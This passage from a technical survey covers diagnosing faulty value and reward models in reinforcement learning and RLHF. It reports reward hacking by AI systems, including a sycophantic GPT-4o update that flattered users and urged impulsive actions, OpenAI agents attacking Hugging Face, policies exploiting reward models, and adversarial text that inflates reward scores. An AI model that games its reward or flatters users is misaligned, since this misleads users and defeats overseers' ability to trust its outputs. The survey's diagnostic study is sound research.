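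The opponent with the 91 percent win rate won without a ring, by getting KataGo to give away two stones when it could not take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Wu reports that both heads miss this sequence of two or three moves and that their predictions don't change with the version of the repetition rule. Search corrects this error more easily than the ring error because the sequence is so short.

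The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause of the ring error. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, since playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions. KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. These are improvements in average strength, which was already superhuman in the networks that lost to ring attacks, so they don't show that the new networks can resist those attacks.

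### What developers report about chat assistants

Outsiders can train new opponents against KataGo, but they can't retrain a commercial assistant with one reward removed, so they depend mostly on what the developer chooses to publish.

Sometimes outsiders investigate as well. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a report and two independent research firms published an analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI listed reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way) among four patterns behind the agents' behavior, as quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. That label alone does not identify a faulty reward or show that a learned model produced it. The next three accounts are more specific about the reward, but they come only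 from the companies themselves.

#### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

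This can happen without either reward becoming less accurate. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user feedback, while an agreeable answer scores 0.7 and 0.6. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but if both rewards count equally, the agreeable answer totals 1.3 and the honest one 1.2.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users also went well, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it.

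The trial was not an independent check, because OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to training. Similarly, in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward model detected less overoptimization than an independent judge did.

OpenAI defends thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

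The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI says each change may have contributed and calls its explanation an early assessment. Withdrawing the update removed all the changes at once, so the model's return to more balanced answers suggests that the update caused the problem but does not show which changes were responsible. To measure the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without them and compare the two models.

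#### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO and fixed rules that checked its final answers and their format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more computation and complicated the process.

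During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Fixed rules evidently worked well, but this result does not show how well a learned reward would have worked. The rules also did not cover everything that mattered to users. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek gave the second model, R1, an extra reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance.

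DeepSeek used learned reward models to train R1 on general requests, where no rule can check the answer. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. To limit known biases, DeepSeek averaged four judgments per pair with the answers in random order, discarded pairs whose answers were judged nearly equal, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall.

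DeepSeek reports that the policy exploited the helpfulness model despite these precautions, and a plot shows the reward rising while results on Codeforces programming problems fall. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

The plot is consistent with the policy exploiting faults in the reward model, but training on general requests could also have reduced programming skill without any exploitation. Human ratings of the high-scoring answers would help distinguish these explanations. If people also preferred those answers, the reward model would be right about helpfulness and the loss in programming skill would be a side effect.

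#### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless habit to a particular reward. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of answers but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

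The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. But OpenAI also compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher. Differences between tasks can't explain this result, but the answers with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored them for that reason.

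The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. OpenAI describes a loop much like the earlier example with compliments. The reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model produces more of these answers. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as examples for it to imitate. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

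OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4's answers then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, but its answers mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4's did after the change. Distillation would produce this result if the habit had survived in the reused answers.

However, GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected the new model directly. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. Because it made both changes, a later decline in the habit would not show how much of it came from the reused answers. Removing only the reward would have tested that.

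## Tests of the methods for finding where a value model is wrong

Developers usually judge a value model by a metric that is easy to compute, such as a critic's TD error or a reward model's accuracy on human comparisons. Researchers can test such a metric directly by training policies on several value models and checking whether the models that score better produce better policies. Each value model needs a full training run, which takes a lot of compute, so the two largest tests described here compare only 9 and 13 reward models.

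### TD error

The target in a TD error includes another of the critic's own estimates, so the errors in the two estimates can partly cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that is 1 too high everywhere misses its targets by only 0.01. A critic that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low has value errors of the same size but misses its targets by 1 on average, 100 times as much. TD error still ranks these two critics sensibly for choosing actions, since only the random errors can lead to worse choices.

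Missing data cause a more serious problem, because a critic's TD error can then be zero even when its values are wrong. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* gives an example with two states in which every reward is zero, so every correct value is also zero. The dataset contains one step, from the first state to the second, and the discount factor is 0.99. A critic that puts the first state at 99 and the second at 100 has a TD error of $99 - 0.99 \times 100 = 0$, so further training on this dataset will not correct it. A critic that correctly puts the first state at 0 but puts the second at −100 is more accurate, yet it has a TD error of 99. The paper proves that some critic has wrong values but zero error on every recorded target whenever the data lack a state and action that the policy can reach from the recorded ones.

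The paper then compares two ways of estimating the values of trained policies on five simulated robots. Bellman residual minimization adjusts both the estimate and the target to shrink the TD error. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the estimate and takes its target from a target network. The data came either from the policy itself or from noisier versions of it. The table gives the mean squared TD error and the value error as a percentage of the policy's average true value:

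| Robot and data | Residual minimization: TD error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: TD error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, own data | 0.96 | 3% | 39 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah, noisiest data | 0.09 | 50% | 144 | 25% |
| Humanoid, own data | 1.11 | 6% | 46 | 2% |
| Humanoid, noisiest data | 0.07 | 63% | 484 | 10% |

On the humanoid's noisiest data, fitted Q-evaluation had almost 7,000 times the TD error but less than a sixth of the value error. It also had the lower value error on all the other noisy datasets.

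TD error was more informative among critics that the same method had trained on the policy's own data, where lower TD error went with lower value error. A developer can therefore use it to monitor training with one method on fresh data from the current policy, but not to compare methods. The experiments evaluated fixed policies, so they do not measure the effect on a policy that learns from the critic. On that question, the paper cites earlier offline studies in which TD error only weakly predicted which policy would perform best.

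Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, used eight small problems, including grid mazes and a simplified pendulum, where a computer can calculate the correct values. This let them replace one source of error at a time with an exact calculation. They found that too many updates on the same samples made the critic overfit and the policy worse.

To test how much better rules for when to stop fitting could improve returns, they saved the critic at many points within each round of fitting. One rule kept the critic with the lowest exact Bellman error, and another kept the critic whose greedy policy earned the most. These rules improved returns modestly. A real learner cannot apply them because it does not have the exact errors and returns they require, but the result supports monitoring TD error on fresh data for signs of overfitting.

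Shifts in the training data were also a poor warning sign, though researchers often blame unstable Q-learning on the data changing as the policy changes. Fu and colleagues measured this change exactly and found that it had little relationship with returns. Giving more weight to samples with large TD errors changed the data distribution most, yet performed well. Training distributions that covered states and actions more evenly generally led to better policies, however much they shifted.

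### Ranking accuracy

Most reward model benchmarks report ranking accuracy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested how well this accuracy predicts the results of training. They used nine popular reward models to train separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. To make a training pair for each prompt, the researchers used the reward model's highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and took the rejected one from a random place in its ranking.

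Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the models' answers. The best copy scored 1216 and the original model scored 1178, so users would prefer the copy's answer to the original's about 55 percent of the time. The copies trained with four of the nine reward models scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the original.

A reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same website best predicted these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Its accuracy in ranking 20 whole chat models had almost no correlation with them. Ranking whole models averages over many answers, so mistakes about individual answers can cancel out, but training uses the individual answers.

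Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the results. The researchers had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the correlation shows only that a higher score did not identify the better of several strong reward models. RewardBench may still separate good reward models from bad ones.

The correlation of 0.77 is imprecise because it comes from only nine reward models, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one's correlation may be partly due to chance. Judging each reward model by its weakest categories of prompts raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any category, but the increase is far too small to establish this with nine models.

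Using DPO also limits the test. Each copy learned from a fixed set of the original model's answers, so it could not produce new answers during training that the reward model would overrate. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different things from a reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do.

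### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues used their theory of harmful and benign errors to design harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answer still scores below the average of the policy's own answers to that prompt.

Suppose a reward model gives the policy's answers to a prompt an average score of 2, and scores the preferred answer 0.5 and the rejected one 1. The ranking is wrong, but training should make both answers less likely, so harm-aware accuracy does not count the error. If the rejected answer scored 3, training could make it more likely, and the error would count.

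To test the measure, the researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, repeating each combination three times. ArmoRM provided the true reward. They measured accuracy on prompts used in training and also on RewardBench 2, a 2025 successor to RewardBench, after replacing its labels with ArmoRM's preferences. The rank correlations below, calculated from the paper's published results, relate each measure to the gain in true reward:

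| Policy | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Using harm-aware accuracy improved predictions for the two Llama models but made little difference for the others. With 13 reward models, a correlation must be above about 0.55 or below about −0.55 to be clearly different from zero. Only the correlation of −0.9 meets this threshold, and it means that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 produced smaller gains. Shang and colleagues conclude that developers should test reward models on prompts similar to those they will use in training.

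The researchers also tried giving more weight to answers the policy is likely to write, but this did not help consistently. They repeated the main comparison for one of the Llama models with a different source of true reward and reached similar conclusions.

Many of the gains were nearly equal (on Qwen, 11 of the 13 lay between 2.1 and 2.3), so a low correlation partly reflects how hard it is to rank reward models that work about equally well. It matters more whether a measure can reveal that a reward model will ruin the policy, and neither kind of accuracy did so here. Internlm2-1.8b-reward ranked 82.8 percent of the training comparisons correctly, the sixth-best result, but training on it lowered Llama 3.2 1B's true reward by 1.9, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 0.9 percent of the time.

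The same reward model gave OLMo its largest gain. Its harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for both policies, 85.0 percent for Llama and 85.4 percent for OLMo, so this measure could not have predicted the difference in their results.

Harm-aware accuracy also misses some errors by design. A reward model that scored every answer in the dataset below the policy's average would get a perfect result, even if it ranked every pair wrongly and some of the answers were excellent. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward to predict training results reliably.

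### Searching for answers that a reward model overrates

A fixed set of comparisons cannot include every answer that a policy will find during training, so researchers can instead search deliberately for overrated answers. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* with process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the finished answer.

The study put two families of models for mathematics through three increasingly demanding tests. Skywork's models estimate the chance of success at each step, and a solution's overall score is the score of its last step. Qwen's model looks for the first mistake, so the overall score is the lowest step score.

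In the mildest test, the researchers edited existing solutions. Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics lowered the average score by only 0.01 with Qwen and 0.02 with the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by only 0.15. Qwen's score also changed more than Skywork's when the researchers changed the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted it.

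The next test used the reward model's gradients to find text that raised the scores of flawed solutions. With 100 added tokens, the average score from the smaller Skywork model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the scores of solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model was much less vulnerable, and its scores on the new problems rose only from 0.32 to 0.38. The search did not raise Qwen's scores. Each set contained only eight solutions, so these figures are rough.

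Qwen's model looked safest in these two tests, but the third, which used each reward model to train a policy, gave a different result. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME competition problems. With Qwen's reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical mistake, so its lowest step score is high.

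With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. AIME problems may be too hard for such a small policy under any reward, so the low accuracy does not by itself prove that the reward model caused it. Training the same policy with a reward for correct final answers would help separate the two explanations.

A further experiment gives better evidence of exploitation. On new problems, the original policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641. When the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without intending to change the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so about 43 percent of the gain depended on wording. The other 57 percent remained after rewording, but it did not necessarily come from better reasoning, since a reward model can also overrate wrong mathematics.

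The failed search on Qwen shows why an unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of safety. The search tested text added to existing solutions, but the policy found a way to avoid writing a solution. A successful attack proves that overrated text exists, but a policy may never produce that text in ordinary training.

### Scoring the policy's own failures

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that developers can run before training. It studied visual reward models, which score a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. In the main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle of several drawers. The simulator recorded whether the robot succeeded, opened the wrong drawer or failed in another way.

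Training on the reward model Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1 percent. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Success rose in both cases, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the problem with Robometer. The two sets of runs started from the same policy and used the same training method, so the reward caused the difference.

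Robometer's overall accuracy was also high. It scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17 percent of all failures. In most of the other 83 percent, the robot made little progress, and Robometer scored successes above these other failures about 91 percent of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average, $0.17 \times 54 + 0.83 \times 91 = 85$ percent.

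The check follows from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each outcome's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Let $p(c)$ be the share of attempts that end in outcome $c$. When optimization is weak, so that $1/\beta$ is close to zero, this share changes at the rate

$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

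An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the average of all attempts. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes should become more common at nearly the same relative rate, even though the reward model correctly scores successes slightly higher on average.

The check requires running the initial policy, labeling its attempts and comparing the average scores. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The check flagged five of the nine studies and cleared the other four, and all nine predictions were correct. Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training.

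In one flagged case, the task was to stack a red cube on a block, with a similar decoy nearby. Training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 percent. In two other arrangements of the cubes, the check predicted that training would not increase this error, and training eliminated it.

In the stacking task, the policy chose a cube by its position, so picking the decoy usually replaced picking the correct cube. The right comparison was therefore between the decoy's score and the correct cube's score, not between the decoy's score and the average of all attempts. Someone using the check has to know which outcomes can replace each other. The nine studies also cover only two tasks, and most use Robometer.

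The effect carried over to a real robot. In 120 trials for each reward, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.0 percent for those trained on task completion. The initial policy did so 8.3 percent of the time.

The researchers also corrected the reward. After each simulated attempt, they put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, rendered new images and had Robometer score those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no credit. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back did not prevent the problem, so the improvement came from moving them.

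The check covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already produces. The average score can also mislead under strong optimization, because the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. A kind of failure with a low average score could still become more common if a few examples scored extremely high.

### Distances between reward functions

Another approach compares a learned reward directly with the true one. EPIC (Gleave et al., 2021) and STARC (Skalse et al., 2024) first remove differences that cannot change how policies rank, such as a change of scale, and then measure the distance between the two reward functions. Both papers relate this distance to how much a policy that is optimal for one reward could lose, at most, under the other.

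*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that these methods assume access to the true reward, which RLHF does not provide. They are therefore better suited to experiments with a simulated judge than to a chatbot trained on human preferences.

Training can also be slow when the distance is small. The earlier reward model that compressed three outputs' scores to between 0.49 and 0.51 would be at distance zero from the true reward, although it made training 50 times slower. Shang and colleagues criticize these measures more generally for ignoring how reward errors affect policy-gradient training.

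### Choosing a check

Each method needs different data and can miss different errors:

| Diagnostic | Data needed | Error it finds | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD error on fresh data | Recorded steps | Overfitting and inconsistent estimates | Errors shared by successive states, or hidden by missing data |
| Monte Carlo comparison | Repeated runs from the same state | Size and direction of a critic's error | Faults in the reward itself |
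| Ranking accuracy | Labeled comparisons | Reward models that often disagree with people | Overrated answers outside the comparisons |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Labeled comparisons and samples from the policy | Wrong rankings that could attract the policy | Excellent answers with low scores |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several value models | Errors that differ between models | Errors that the models share |
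| Average score of each kind of failure | Labeled attempts by the initial policy | Known failures that training would encourage | Failures nobody has labeled |
| Search for overrated text | The reward model's weights | Text with an inflated score | Faults outside the search |
| Trial training run | An independent measure of quality | Faults that the policy learns to exploit | Faults that need longer training or another policy |
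| Reward distance | The true reward | Differences in how rewards rank policies | Scores too close together for fast learning |

When a policy stops improving, a developer should first compare its learned score with an independent measure at several points in training. The independent measure could be the actual return in a simulator, an automatic checker or new human ratings, but not a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward model.

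If the learned score keeps rising while the independent measure stays flat or falls, the reward model is the most likely cause. The developer can then label a sample of the policy's outputs by type of failure and compare the average score for each type. Reading the highest-scoring outputs may also reveal a failure that nobody had thought to label. New comparisons should include these outputs.

If both measures are flat, the next check is how much scores vary between answers to the same prompt. Almost equal scores can mean that the reward model compresses them, that the policy has settled on a mediocre kind of answer, or that the policy already solves most of the training problems.

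If scores vary and the method uses a critic, the developer can detect divergence with almost no computation by looking for estimates above the largest possible return. Repeated rollouts from a few dozen states can then measure less obvious errors. The rollouts should include actions that the policy usually rejects, because the critic may be limiting the policy's performance by underrating one of them. This check matters most for methods that bootstrap heavily.

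The strongest test is to replace the suspected part and continue training from the same checkpoint. Values from repeated rollouts can replace a critic's estimates, and a reliable checker can replace a reward model on a subset of tasks. If the policy improves with the replacement but not in an otherwise identical run without it, the original value model was limiting the policy on those tasks. If neither run improves, the cause may be exploration, the policy's capacity or the method that turns values into actions.

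Benchmark accuracy is most useful when choosing a new reward model. It can help exclude clearly poor candidates, but short training runs with the intended policy are a better way to choose among the rest.
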